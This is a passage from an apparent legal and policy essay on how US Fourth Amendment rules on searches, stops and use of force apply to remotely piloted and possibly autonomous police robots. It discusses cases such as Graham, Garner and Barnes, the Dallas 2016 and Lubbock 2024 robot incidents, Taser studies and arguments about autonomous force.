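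A warrant to search a house would not by itself allow police to use a robot. Under another of the project's rules, they would need specific reasons for using one and would have to record them beforehand in a form that nobody could alter. A suspected trap, dangerous people inside or a space that officers cannot safely reach would qualify. The project's reason for this extra step is that many people have never encountered a police robot, and one that looks military could frighten them. An officer could keep the paperwork light by stating the reasons aloud while wearing a body camera.

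Recording the reasons beforehand also prevents police from inventing them later. If a robot finds a gun under a bed, officers can easily claim afterwards that they had expected one. A judge could decide whether the recorded reasons were good by comparing them with what the officers knew at the time.

### When a robot has detained someone

When it is unclear whether police have seized someone, courts ask whether a reasonable person in that position would have felt free to leave. They developed this test for encounters with human officers, and most people have no experience of walking away from a police robot, so a robot's movement could feel more or less threatening than the same movement by an officer.

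Following someone does not usually count as seizing him. In *Michigan v. Chesternut* (1988), a Detroit police car drove alongside a running man for a short distance, and the Supreme Court found that the officers had not seized him. They had not used the siren or flashing lights, ordered him to stop or blocked his way. By the same reasoning, a robot could follow someone at a distance without seizing him. Staying a metre behind him for ten streets would be more likely to count as a seizure, especially if the robot announced that police were coming.

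Blocking someone's path can be a seizure even with no officer beside him. *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989) concerned a man who died when his stolen car hit a lorry that police had placed across the road to stop him. The Court held that police seize someone when they stop him by a means they intended for that purpose. A robot parked across a pavement to keep a man there acts as a roadblock. If it blocks him only because its software is steering round a pushchair, there is no seizure, because nobody intended to stop him. Joh imagines a swarm of robots, each weighing less than a pound, that surrounds a suspicious person. He could easily step over one of them, but if police set the swarm to close in on him, they would have seized him once he could not get out.

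Unlike a physical barrier, an order seizes someone only if they obey it. If the pilot tells the man to stay and he runs, the police have not yet seized him, according to *California v. Hodari D.* (1991). If the robot's arm then closes on his wrist to hold him, the police have seized him even if he breaks free, because the Court decided in *Torres v. Madrid* (2021) that using physical force on someone's body to restrain them is enough. Whether the pilot may use that much force is a separate question.

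In the imagined shift, the pilot can ask to see inside the man's bag without any suspicion, and the search is lawful if he freely agrees. But if the robot is blocking his path and the pilot has no reasonable suspicion, a court will probably treat his agreement as the result of an unlawful detention. The pilot can avoid this by moving the robot aside and telling the man that he may refuse. If the pilot orders the man to open the bag, his compliance is not consent, and the police need another legal basis for the search.

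#### Holding a suspect for a distant officer

In Joh's hypothetical, a vehicle detains a suspect and a distant officer does the questioning.

Police need reasonable suspicion when a stop begins, which here is when the vehicle restrains the man. Nothing he tells the officer five minutes later can justify having held him until then. No person suspects him of anything before the officer connects, so the stop is lawful only if the software's flag can supply reasonable suspicion.

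A prosecutor might compare the software to another police department. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court let officers stop a man because of a wanted notice from a neighbouring force, provided that force had reasonable suspicion when it issued the notice. The comparison works better when the vehicle stops a man because his face matches that of someone with an arrest warrant than when it stops him for pulling at car doors. In the first case, a judge has at least found grounds to arrest the person named in the warrant, although the match may be wrong, while in the second nobody has assessed the facts.

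The same vehicle sends out a tiny drone during the detention to take a DNA sample for identification. The Supreme Court treats a cheek swab as a search. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), it allowed police to swab people arrested for serious crimes, but that ruling does not cover a man they have only stopped. Without a warrant or his consent, the sample would probably be unlawful even if the stop was justified.

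*Policing Police Robots* uses the vehicle to introduce questions about police machines, not as a model to copy. A small change would leave the decision to detain to the officer. The vehicle would stop at a distance and alert the officer, who would look at the man and decide whether to block his way. This would take perhaps half a minute, and some suspects would leave in that time. A police department that finds this delay unacceptable is asking for a robot that can coerce people on its own.

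Isaacs and colleagues think it would be reasonable either to forbid robots from stopping people or to allow stops only under a human officer's supervision, because a robot's appearance and way of speaking may make people trust the police less. If a department does allow robot stops, existing limits on the length of a stop should apply in full. Courts set no fixed maximum but ask whether police worked quickly to confirm or dismiss their suspicion. A pilot who can speak to the person at once could shorten the stop, but it will take longer if the robot holds the person for half an hour while an officer drives there.

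### One traffic stop from flag to release

A driverless patrol car with a remote pilot, like the one Miami-Dade hopes to have eventually, is following a grey saloon at 9 p.m. The saloon's owner is a 64-year-old woman.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate check | A camera reads the number plate and the software looks up the owner | Software | None needed, because the plate is in public view |
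| Flag | The database lists the owner's driving licence as suspended | Software | None needed, because nobody has stopped her |
| Checking the flag | The pilot looks at the driver, who could be 64 | Pilot | None needed yet |
| Stop | The pilot switches on the flashing lights and she pulls over | Pilot | Reasonable suspicion, as in *Kansas v. Glover* |
| Questions | The pilot asks for her licence, registration and insurance | Pilot | A routine part of a traffic stop |
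| Order to get out | The pilot could tell her to leave the car | Pilot | Officer safety, which hardly applies |
| Weapons search | The camera shows a hunting knife on the floor | Pilot | *Michigan v. Long*, which hardly applies |
| Checking the record | The licensing office says it restored her licence on Monday | Pilot | The original suspicion, until the answer comes |
| Release | The pilot tells her she can go | Pilot | No remaining basis for holding her |

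What the pilot sees of the driver can affect whether a stop is lawful. The Supreme Court said in *Glover* that a deputy could no longer assume the owner was driving if the owner was in his sixties and the driver visibly in her twenties. A pilot who switches on the lights without looking could therefore miss a fact that makes the stop unlawful. The deputy in *Glover* typed in the plate number himself, according to the American Constitution Society essay. A robot reads every plate it passes, so it will create far more chances for this mistake.

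In an ordinary stop, the officer could order the woman out of her car without giving a reason. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Pennsylvania v. Mimms* (1977), mainly because a seated driver can reach for a gun unseen and traffic may hit an officer standing by the window. Neither danger affects a remote pilot, and getting out would expose the woman to the traffic instead. The knife is not a good reason for the pilot to search for weapons either, because she has threatened nobody and no officer is within her reach.

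The answer could be different for equipment that leaves an officer close by. *Police Magazine*'s "Could a Robot Make Traffic Stops Safer?" (2019) describes a prototype called GoBetween, which travels along a rod from the police car to the driver's window and lets the officer and driver talk. A spike strip in front of the rear wheels keeps the motorist from driving off. The officer stays in the police car, out of traffic but within range of a gun, so some of the reasoning in *Mimms* and *Long* would still apply.

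The stop may last only as long as the police reasonably need to deal with the suspended licence and make the usual checks. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), a Nebraska officer gave a driver a written warning, then kept him another seven or eight minutes so a drug dog could circle the car. The Supreme Court ruled that police could not extend a finished stop, even briefly, without reasonable suspicion of something else. The pilot therefore cannot hold the woman while a robot with a chemical sensor comes from the next district. She also should not have to wait because the pilot has turned to another flag, since that delay has nothing to do with her licence.

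The licensing office answers after three minutes, and the pilot no longer has a reason to detain her. Before returning control to the software, the pilot has to tell her so and switch off the flashing lights. If the lights stay on, a reasonable driver will stay where she is, and the police will still be detaining her.

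## How much force may a pilot use when no officer is in danger?

American courts have no separate test for force that police use through a robot. They would judge a pilot by the standard they apply to an officer on the street. An officer can often justify force by citing danger to himself. A pilot in a control room cannot, but can still cite danger to bystanders or to officers at the scene. In some encounters the law should therefore allow a pilot less force than an officer, though courts have yet to say how much less.

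### The tests for police force

The general test comes from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic in North Carolina, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out again. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. By the time the officer learned that nothing had happened in the shop, Graham had a broken foot from the encounter. The US Supreme Court used his case to establish the objective reasonableness test. The Congressional Research Service's *Excessive Force and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) lists three things that courts weigh:

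- how serious the suspected crime is
- whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to officers or other people
- whether the suspect is resisting arrest or trying to flee.

*Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) covers deadly force against someone running away. A Memphis officer shot Edward Garner, an unarmed 15-year-old, in the back of the head as he climbed a fence with a stolen purse and ten dollars. The Court replaced a common-law rule that allowed officers to kill a fleeing felon as a last resort. Police may now use deadly force to prevent an escape only if they have probable cause to believe that the suspect threatens serious physical harm to them or others, and they must give a warning where feasible.

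The Court reasoned in part that the old rule dated from a time when officers could kill almost only in a hand-to-hand struggle, which put them in danger too. *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment* (Wanebo, 2018) argues that the rule should be updated again for robots, because police can now kill from safety and without a line of sight.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must consider the events leading up to an officer's use of force as well as the moment itself. Roberto Felix, an officer outside Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid road tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the car's door sill and two seconds later fired inside, killing him. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car, and found the shooting lawful. The justices unanimously sent the case back. Under their opinion,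 which FindLaw reproduces, the inquiry "has no time limit", so the reason for the stop, for example, is also relevant.

A court reviewing a pilot's decision can therefore look at the flag that started the encounter, the warnings the pilot gave and how close the pilot drove the robot. But a Harvard Law Review comment on *Barnes v. Felix* calls the ruling narrow, and the Court expressly left open whether it counts against officers that they created the danger themselves. That question could matter a great deal for robots, because a pilot who drives one at a frightened man with a gun may provoke the shots that then seem to justify killing him.

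The Court has never required police to use the least force that would work. A pilot could often back the robot away and wait, but a judge would not have to find force unlawful just because the pilot chose not to.

### What changes when the pilot is safe

| What courts consider | Officer within reach of the suspect | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the crime | Counts | Counts equally |
| Danger to the person using force | Often decisive | None |
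| Danger to bystanders or other officers | Counts | Counts equally |
| Resistance | May injure the officer | May damage the robot or free the suspect |
| Flight | The suspect may get away | The suspect may get away, but the robot has filmed him |
| Time to decide | Often seconds | Often longer, unless someone else is in danger |
| Warning before deadly force | Sometimes impossible | Usually possible through the loudspeaker |

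Suppose a man with a knife walks towards a robot in an empty car park and ignores an order to stop. An officer in the robot's place might lawfully shoot him, but the pilot could not, because the man is not threatening anyone. If he turns and runs at a woman a few metres away, the pilot has as strong a reason to use force as an officer would, and as little time to decide.

Under Supreme Court precedent, danger to the public is enough to justify force. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the Court approved an officer's decision to ram a fleeing car, although this was likely to injure or kill the driver, because the chase endangered other people on the road. Justice Kavanaugh's concurring opinion in *Barnes* separates danger to the public from danger to the officer less clearly. He writes that when a driver pulls away, an officer can let the driver go, give chase, try to disable the car or cling to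 it, and that all of these are risky for the officer, the driver or the public. A pilot faces none of the officer's risks. The fleeing driver might still hit someone, but that reason for using force depends on the driver's conduct, and it is weak when the offence is an unpaid toll.

The man by the parked cars is an easier case, even if he breaks away from the robot and runs. The suspected crime is minor, he has threatened nobody and the police have his face on video. Courts accept that the power to stop someone includes some physical coercion, so a light hold on his sleeve might be lawful, but an electric shock would be very hard to justify.

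A suspect may attack the robot itself. Tokson argues that police robots should never use deadly force to defend themselves, because the law currently treats them as property. This limit should apply to pilots as well as software, since American law generally forbids deadly force to protect property alone, however expensive. The case is harder when the robot is shielding someone. If a gunman is shooting at a robot that is the only thing between him and a wounded bystander, the pilot may have good grounds for deadly force because of the danger to the bystander, not the danger to the robot.

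Tokson would also sharply limit robots' use of non-deadly force. Courts excuse some rough handling because officers feel pain, fear and stress, and he points out that robots feel none of these. This argument is weaker when the robot has a pilot, who may panic on another person's behalf, but the pilot isn't in pain and can't claim to have acted in self-defence.

### Dallas, 2016

About 800 people marched through central Dallas on the evening of 7 July 2016 to protest against police killings of Black men. Just before 9 p.m. Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old former army reservist in body armour, parked near the march and opened fire with a rifle. He killed five officers and wounded about a dozen other people, most of them police. An officer's bullet hit him, but he shot his way into a community college and climbed to the second floor.

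By about 9:20 police had trapped Johnson in an alcove off a back hallway, with officers covering both ways out. According to Wanebo, he was behind a brick corner, and the hallway had no windows through which a sniper could fire. To reach him, an officer would have had to cross about nine metres of open floor or open a door within a few feet of his rifle. For four hours Johnson sang, taunted negotiators, exchanged fire with officers and said he had planted bombs around the city.

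At about 12:30 a.m. the police chief, David Brown, asked for creative ideas. Fifteen minutes later he had a plan to send in a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive. He approved it on his way to meet the families of the dead officers. The bomb squad fixed a pound of plastic explosive to the robot's arm and steered the robot down the hallway while Johnson shot at it. Just before 1:30 they set off the charge and killed him. *Policing Police Robots* says this was the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force.

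Johnson's bomb threats turned out to be empty. A grand jury declined to charge the officers, according to WORLD's *Policing robots make the rounds*.

The police have a strong case under *Graham*. Johnson had committed mass murder, he was still shooting, and he said he wanted to kill more officers. He could no longer escape, but *Garner* doesn't limit deadly force to people who are running away. The robot's operator was safe, but the officers at the ends of the hallway were still under fire, so the Dallas case doesn't show what a pilot may do when no officer is in danger.

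#### A stricter test for officers with time to think

Wanebo thinks *Graham* is too lenient in a case like this. Judges defer to officers because they assume a split-second decision, but the Dallas police had hours. He proposes an addition, which he calls the Dallas test, for any officer who has time to think before using deadly force. A court would also consider:

- how long the officers had
- whether they had a non-lethal alternative that would work in that place and was likely to end the encounter safely, and whether they considered it
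- whether the situation was stable or kept changing
- whether the suspect was an imminent threat or only in a position to become one.

Wanebo illustrates the last point with the 2014 death of Laquan McDonald in Chicago. Officers followed McDonald, a teenager with a small folding knife, for nearly half a mile and called for colleagues with a Taser. Then another officer arrived and shot him 16 times. Wanebo writes that McDonald might have become dangerous to someone, but he was walking away and had not attacked anyone.

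Wanebo applies the test to Dallas by considering each alternative. A Taser needs a line of sight, and Johnson's armour might have blocked it. He would have seen a robot coming with a stun grenade. Tear gas might have driven him to charge at the officers under cover of the cloud. Waiting would have let him choose when to act. Wanebo first thought that the police had executed Johnson in retaliation, but he concluded that the killing was reasonable, though reckless. He considers it reckless because it killed the only person who could say where any bombs were, and because the explosion might have set off a bomb on Johnson's body.

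Wanebo's conclusion depends on the bombs Johnson had threatened to set off. If the danger had been confined to the hallway, he writes, imminence might have counted against the police, since Johnson had not hit anyone during the four-hour standoff. But he thinks a reasonable officer could have feared that Johnson would set off a bomb by phone at any moment. Brown, however, said he worried that Johnson would charge at the officers, and Wanebo concedes that it is unclear whether the police considered alternatives at all. This hardly matters under *Graham*, because courts disregard an officer's actual reasons, but it should matter more under a test based on what officers considered.

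He may also dismiss waiting too quickly. He mentions a gunman in Palm Springs, California, who three months later shot three officers, killing two, and barricaded himself in his home. Police captured him alive after 12 hours. Johnson was wounded and surrounded, and four hours is not a long siege. Nobody can know whether Johnson would have surrendered, bled to death or killed someone else.

The test suits piloted robots well, whatever one thinks of its result in Dallas. It would make a pilot explain why backing away was not enough, which current law doesn't. One of Wanebo's complaints was that some courts looked only at the moment of firing. *Barnes* has since fixed that, but judges still do not have to consider whether police had a less forceful option.

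### Lubbock, 2024

In September 2024, officers went to a motel in Lubbock, Texas, to arrest Felix Delarosa, 39. TheBlaze reported that he had violated his parole by tampering with his electronic monitor. Police said he fired at them from his room and kept firing when negotiators arrived. A police sniper then shot him, according to JOE (2024), but he did not come out.

The regional bomb squad sent its robot to the broken window. Delarosa shot at it and threw a sheet over it, but the operator shook off the sheet and released tear gas into the room. After several minutes Delarosa crawled out through the window and the operator drove the robot on top of him, according to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*. TheBlaze reported that the robot also pulled down his trousers. Officers then moved in and took him to an ambulance, according to The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during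 standoff in Texas*. The standoff lasted nearly two hours, and he faced a charge of aggravated assault against a public servant.

Using the gas is easy to justify if the police account is right. Delarosa was armed, he had fired at several people, and talking had failed. His shots at the robot did not endanger its operator, but they showed that he was still willing to fire, and a stray bullet could have hit someone else.

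Pinning him is harder to justify. By then he was on the ground outside, wounded and choking on gas. If he still had the gun, or could reach it, officers could not safely approach, and pinning him protected them. If his hands were visibly empty, the operator could have kept the robot beside him and ordered him to lie still. *Barnes* helps the police because a court would take into account the shots he had fired over the previous two hours, and a reasonable officer would be slow to trust a man who had just done that. A court would probably uphold a brief pin but would have less reason to uphold a long one.

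The force also depends on the machine's weight and where it rests. Brookings' *Lethal robot marks a shift in policing tactics* gives the Dallas robot's weight as 790 pounds (about 360 kilograms). A robot that heavy could stop a person breathing if it rested on his chest, and its operator would not feel him struggling. WORLD's account of Lubbock mentions an exchange of gunfire but leaves out that police had already wounded Delarosa. A judge would need to know about his wounds to decide how dangerous it was to put a robot on top of him.

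As in Dallas, officers were close enough for the suspect to shoot them. Police have mostly used piloted force in sieges, where the tests allow the most force. They would have much weaker grounds for using force on routine patrol, with the pilot miles away and no colleague nearby.

### Should police use robots for force at all?

#### No force for now

The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on all force by police robots, lethal and less-lethal. Police could not arm a robot against people, use one in a way likely to injure anyone, or use one to threaten someone physically. The moratorium could last until a task force had studied the robots, consulted the communities most likely to encounter them, and worked out what safeguards the robots would need.

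The project thinks it unreasonable to give American police a new way of using force while oversight is weak and the law often shields them from liability. It also wants research on how such robots affect people before police start using them. Opponents of armed robots add that weapons can misfire and hackers can take over a machine. A moratorium might help those who favour armed robots too, because a badly handled incident could turn the public against all police robots, including those that search for missing people.

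The Electronic Frontier Foundation campaigned against San Francisco's 2022 plan for lethal robots. Its analyst Matthew Guariglia told WORLD that police have not shown that they need the new semi-autonomous robots, and called them "a solution in need of a problem". This is a good argument against buying more robots, but it is less useful for deciding what a bomb squad should do with a robot it has owned for years when a gunman is already behind a wall.

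A complete ban also has drawbacks in rare emergencies. In Lubbock it would have ruled out both the pin and the gas, although officers can often launch gas through a window from a distance without a robot. The project's separate rule on physical contact would forbid a robot to block anyone's way, except during a rescue or to keep people from a hazard. Read literally, the rule could prevent a pilot from parking an unarmed robot in a school corridor to delay a gunman.

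#### Less-lethal force by pilots

Supporters of this middle position think robots could save suspects' lives as well as officers'. An officer who has to come within reach of an armed man may shoot him. A pilot can send a robot just as close, try gas or an electric shock, and try again if that fails. In one siege that Wanebo describes, police used loudspeakers and a low-flying helicopter to distract a man lying in a field while a robot crept up behind him and took his rifle. He soon surrendered. Ryan Fillman, a sheriff's lieutenant in Lubbock, told WORLD that with a robot, "we don't have to go put a human in harm's way."

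In *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, ACLU analyst Jay Stanley (2016) worries more about less-lethal weapons than about lethal ones. He expects police to overuse the less-lethal ones because the stakes seem lower. Police may also use them in riots, where it is hard to aim at the right person. Less-lethal weapons can also kill. Wanebo cites a count of at least 50 Americans seriously injured, maimed or killed by stun grenades since 2000.

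Both arguments can be right because they concern different situations. Gas from a robot is better than a rifle but worse than ten more minutes of talking. A policy that simply permits less-lethal force by robots would allow gas in both situations, so it would also need to specify what the pilot must have tried first.

#### Lethal force as a last resort

The ACLU's Stanley accepted that police might properly kill by remote control in extraordinary situations, where someone poses a truly imminent threat to life. The organisation firmly rules out armed drones, which move faster, go further from their operators and are therefore easier to misuse. A Brookings commentary takes a similar view of Dallas, where the police knew who the gunman was and lives were at risk. It sees little place for lethal robots in ordinary policing, where the facts are seldom so clear.

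The best argument for keeping this option is that someone else may die without it. If a gunman is killing hostages and a robot can reach him, a ban protects the gunman and leaves the hostages in danger. Police departments that want the power often say they have no current plans to use it, and no department in the United States had killed with a robot again by the time the Policing Project drew up its rules.

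But the rarity of such cases also weakens the argument, because police who buy equipment for an emergency also have it every other day. Stanley reports that sellers began citing the Dallas case to market robots designed to kill. A rule that allows lethal force only as a last resort may not restrain police much either. According to The Rutherford Institute, senior officers could approve lethal force under San Francisco's plan without first trying gentler options if they concluded those options would fail.

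Tokson also wants human operators to control deadly force manually in most cases where a robot is defending civilians. He recalls the night in 2024 when South Korea's president sent troops into the National Assembly. A spokeswoman for an opposition party grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked whether he was ashamed, and the soldier backed down. Tokson uses this to show what a government gains from machines that obey every order. A pilot can still refuse an order, but the spokeswoman could not have confronted a pilot in person.

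### Does safety make pilots more restrained?

The two sides of this debate make different assumptions about how pilots behave, and Reason magazine describes both. A pilot who isn't afraid may have less cause to escalate, but police may also use force more if it becomes safer for them. Some suspects might fear a robot less than an armed officer and see no need to fight, while others might panic and run.

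Distance could also make the suspect seem less like a person. Opponents of armed robots fear that police will use force more readily against someone they see on a screen. Stanley adds that a pilot with a limited view of the scene may use force on the wrong person.

There are too few recorded incidents to settle this question. Fillman's office in Lubbock uses robots up to several times a month, but American police are known to have used one to kill or pin a suspect in very few cases. That suggests some restraint, but most of these robots were not built as weapons, and there seems to be no national count of less serious force, such as gas. The few cases that made the news also cannot show how often a robot helped police avoid a shooting.

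Research on Tasers is an imperfect comparison, but Tasers also gave officers a way to use force at lower risk to themselves. In a trial with the City of London Police in 2016 and 2017, Barak Ariel and colleagues at the University of Cambridge randomly chose which shifts would include an officer with a Taser. Police used force 48 per cent more often on those shifts, though they hardly ever fired the Taser. Assaults on officers doubled, from a very small number. The researchers suspected that the sight of a weapon made people more aggressive.

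Chicago gave Tasers to ordinary patrol officers in 2010, and the economists Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger compared the periods before and after. Taser use rose sharply. At first, officers mostly used Tasers in addition to other kinds of force, but after retraining they more often used them instead of other force. Fewer officers got hurt, but injuries to civilians did not fall, and the economists found no evidence that police fired their guns less.

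These results support Stanley's worry about less-lethal weapons more than the hope that such weapons will replace guns. They are weaker evidence about pilots, because the studies don't test what happens when the officer is somewhere else. An officer with a Taser is still close enough for a suspect to hit, and may use force out of fear. A visible weapon on the officer's belt may also provoke people in a way that an unarmed robot would not.

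A police academy could test that at fairly low cost by putting officers through the same simulated encounters, some in person and some through a robot, and recording how often they used force and whether it was justified. Until someone does, departments have more reason to expect that a new weapon will increase the use of force than that a pilot's safety will reduce it. The Chicago retraining also suggests that clear rules and practice can change how much force officers use.

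### What a robot can do without a gun

The argument for lethal robots often depends on the example of an active shooter, so it matters whether an unarmed robot could help. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, tested this with 150 men, most of them in their twenties, who played a school shooter. Each walked through a virtual copy of Columbine High School in Colorado, the scene of a 1999 massacre, and had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as he could.

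For 120 of the men, a robot on each floor tried to interfere. In some versions, it raced to where it predicted the shooter would be in five seconds. In another, it followed five metres behind. It either did nothing else, used a siren and flashing lights, or used those with puffs of smoke. The other 30 men faced no robot.

| Robot's behaviour | Average number of victims | Change from no robot |
|---|---|---|
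| No robot | 35.2 | – |
| Gets in the way, no other distraction | 32.1 | 9% fewer |
| Gets in the way, siren and lights | 29.2 | 17% fewer |
| Follows behind, siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 | 30% fewer |
| Gets in the way, siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 | 47% fewer |

The large reduction in the last row remained statistically significant after McClurg corrected for testing many hypotheses. The average for all robot groups combined was about a quarter lower than with no robot, but that difference was just short of significance after the correction.

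Smoke seems to account for most of the reduction in victims. Adding it to a robot that was already getting in the way with its siren and lights on cut the number of victims by about a third, while adding the siren and lights made no significant difference. No group in the experiment faced smoke without a robot, so we can't tell how much of the benefit would come from smoke machines in the ceiling.

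Conditions also favoured the robots. They always knew where the shooter was, their sensors made no errors and they moved 30 per cent faster than he walked. Real smoke might also slow pupils trying to escape, which McClurg leaves for later work. The men playing the shooter were volunteers, although McClurg cites earlier research in which people in this role fired about as many shots, and hit about as many victims, as real school shooters.

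The experiment provides no direct evidence about pilots, because its robots steered themselves. A pilot would react more slowly than this software, and half a second's delay matters when the target is moving. But a pilot could hold back the smoke while children were running past, or stop if the person with the gun turned out to be a police officer. If a real robot achieved even a fraction of the experiment's reduction in victims, a department could prepare for a school shooting by fitting a robot with smoke and a siren, without giving it a weapon that could also be used at a protest.

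## Why is the question of autonomous search and force set aside?

American writers on police robots and force usually assume that a person gives the order. Many say so in a sentence or two and leave robots that decide for themselves to later work. They have four main reasons: American police are not known to use robots that do, existing law is easier to apply when a human decides, human control keeps a person responsible, and autonomous coercion raises separate moral and political objections.

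These are good reasons to discuss pilots separately, but weaker reasons to postpone the question of autonomous search and force. Software can end up searching or detaining people even if no police department intended it to.

### Who sets it aside

Wanebo sets the question aside most explicitly. He describes the Dallas robot as a remotely controlled vehicle that could do only what its operator commanded, and treats it as an extension of the officer. He considers research on armed robots that make their own decisions important for "a future that is undoubtedly coming", but that research is not his subject.

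*Robots Don't Kill People (at Least Not Yet)*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, takes the same approach to San Francisco's 2022 plan for lethal robots. According to the post, the robot is a weapon and the ordinary rules on deadly force apply, because a human would still push the button, just as a human now pulls a trigger. If armed AI robots one day make independent decisions, that may call for "additional thinking". The ACLU's Stanley calls autonomous force a separate issue that the United States is "far from ready to contemplate".

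Paul Scharre, who helped create American policy on autonomous weapons in war, also says that police robots are not autonomous, because a human still controls them (Shapiro and Scott, 2022, *San Francisco Considers Allowing Law Enforcement Robots to Use Lethal Force*).

Blanchard (2023), in *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict*, complains that press coverage confused San Francisco's bomb-disposal robots with the autonomous weapons used in war. Wired reported that the city's police had proposed robots that could kill without human intervention, but Blanchard found no evidence for this. He still thinks the confusion raises the pressing question of what would follow if a police department did ask for autonomous weapons.

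Some writers discuss the question of autonomous search and force. *Policing Police Robots* predicts that some police robots will be artificially intelligent machines able to use legitimate force on people, and Reid discusses an imagined robot officer called Joe Roboto. Isaacs and colleagues answer the question in a few lines, calling lethal autonomous weapons for police a "non-starter".

Tokson doesn't set the question aside either. He wants human control to be the default for deadly force. He also wants courts to treat control by a human officer as one factor among several when they decide whether a robot's force was reasonable, so a court could in principle accept some autonomous force.

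Nearly all these statements are about force, and most are about killing. They hardly mention robots that decide by themselves to search someone, although such robots need much less machinery than ones that decide to shoot.

### Are police using such machines?

Police robots in the United States do not appear to be conducting searches or using force autonomously. Isaacs and colleagues wrote in 2023 that robots could help with arrests but were not making them independently. The more recent incidents also involved human pilots. In June 2026, the sheriff's office in Sacramento County, California, posted a video of a drone using a powerful magnet to pull a knife from the hand of a suspect hiding in the corner of a garage. Schneier on Security's *Robot Police Officers* (2026) quotes the office as saying that its drone pilots had found him there, and the video shows an officer in goggles flying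 the drone.

The evidence is less clear for other countries. Tokson reports that some Chinese police robots knock suspects over or immobilise them with a net gun, but he doesn't say whether software or an operator makes that decision. The AnBot needed an operator's command to use its electric fork, but that is only one design, from 2016.

A court can reasonably ignore machines that police don't use, since it rules on events that have already happened. Wanebo could ignore them too, because he wrote about one real killing. Legislators have less excuse, because they can write rules before police departments have spent money on a machine and vendors have built a business on it. They may also find it harder to act later. Isaacs and colleagues cite Joh's prediction that police will resist any ban on lethally armed robots once criminals start using them.

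There may also be no obvious moment to start. Anderson and Waxman, who write about military weapons, expect autonomy to arrive gradually over several decades, as people conclude that machines do certain tasks better. Stanley also expects robots to take over steering and aiming from their operators. A police department might buy software that steadies the robot's arm, then an update that makes the arm follow a moving wrist, then one that closes the gripper when the wrist comes within reach. Each would look like a small improvement to a remote-controlled robot.

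### Is the law easier to apply to a human decision?

When a pilot uses force, a court can ask what the pilot saw and whether a reasonable officer would have done the same. If software decides to use force, the court has no officer whose knowledge it can examine.

But American law already deals with devices that use force when nobody is there to decide. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a man broke into an empty Iowa farmhouse to take old bottles and jars. The owners had rigged a shotgun to a bedroom door, and it shot him in the leg. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against them, on the principle that people may not use a device to do what they could not lawfully do in person. Similarly, the police in *Brower* seized a driver when he hit the lorry they had put across the road, even though no officer made a new decision as he approached.

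A court could apply the same reasoning to police who set a robot to shock anyone climbing a certain fence. It would probably find this unlawful, because an officer standing there could not lawfully shock a child fetching a ball. The case is harder if the robot's software usually distinguishes the child from a burglar. The court would then have to assess the software's method of making decisions, including its error rate, which *Graham* was not written to address.

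So the second reason is true but incomplete. It explains why an article about pilots can rely on existing cases, but it also means that the law most needs work on autonomous force.

### Does a person stay responsible?

The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published a legal comment on the Dallas killing. According to the comment, the operator of a remote-controlled robot is as liable as if he had walked over and placed the bomb himself, so the accountability problems of autonomous weapons don't arise.

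If a robot used force autonomously, the police could blame the manufacturer, and the manufacturer could blame the way the police used the robot. Isaacs and colleagues expect serious harms to go without a remedy, partly because of qualified immunity, an American doctrine that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In practice, courts often look for an earlier case with nearly identical facts, which the first person injured by an autonomous police robot would not have.

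Adding a pilot solves this only if the pilot really makes the decision. Suppose software picks out a man, estimates that he is armed and recommends a shock, and the pilot has three seconds to respond. The law could hold the pilot responsible, which would give the man someone to sue if he were injured. But it would do little to prevent the injury, because three seconds is too short to discover that the software is wrong. Isaacs and colleagues also worry that when several people watch remotely and share the decision, each may feel less responsible. They accept, however, that a group may be calmer than one officer on the street.

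### Can software judge threat and necessity?

The philosopher Peter Asaro raises a technical objection to letting police robots use force autonomously. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016), he describes a "deadly design problem" in which engineers must either work out how a robot should behave when it may hurt or kill someone, or rule out such encounters altogether. He accepts that software might recognise raised hands, but applying the legal guidelines on force is harder.

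He explains the difficulty at more length in a preliminary draft from the same year, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*. Machines could already aim and fire a weapon with some accuracy in 2016. To use it lawfully, they would also have to judge:

- whether force is necessary at all
- whether they are using it on the right person
- whether the amount of force is proportionate to the danger.

Officers make these judgements by estimating what a person can do and intends to do, which takes a great deal of social knowledge. A man who puts his hand inside his coat could be reaching for a gun, a phone or an inhaler. A woman who ignores a shouted order may be deaf. Asaro lists other people who need particular care, including children, pregnant women, people with a mental illness and people who use a cane or a prosthetic limb.

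He also asks which rules the engineers should program. He thinks American law and police policies allow too much force, so a robot that followed them perfectly would still be dangerous. Requiring it only to match human officers would set a very low standard. Fair treatment in each encounter would not be enough either if police sent the robots mainly to poor and minority neighbourhoods.

Progress since 2016 has weakened part of this objection. Software can now label events in street video, although the system that Zhou and colleagues tested still missed many of them. Machines may not always be worse than officers at telling a phone from a gun.

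The rest of the objection applies however accurate the robot's perception is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the man is reaching for a gun. Better cameras could make that estimate more accurate, but someone would still have to decide whether the risk justifies breaking his wrist to protect the people near him. If engineers wrote a threshold into the software, they would be setting police policy in advance for every encounter. Asaro concludes that robotics researchers should adopt a moratorium on designing any robot that uses violent or lethal force on people, and consider laws to prohibit such robots.

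### The argument from dignity

Some people would object to autonomous force even if the software's decisions were as good as a good officer's. When police hold someone down or lock him up, they take away his control over his own body. On this view, that is legitimate only if another person has considered him as an individual and could have decided to leave him alone. Software can classify him as a threat, but it doesn't understand what pain or imprisonment would mean to him, so it treats him as an object.

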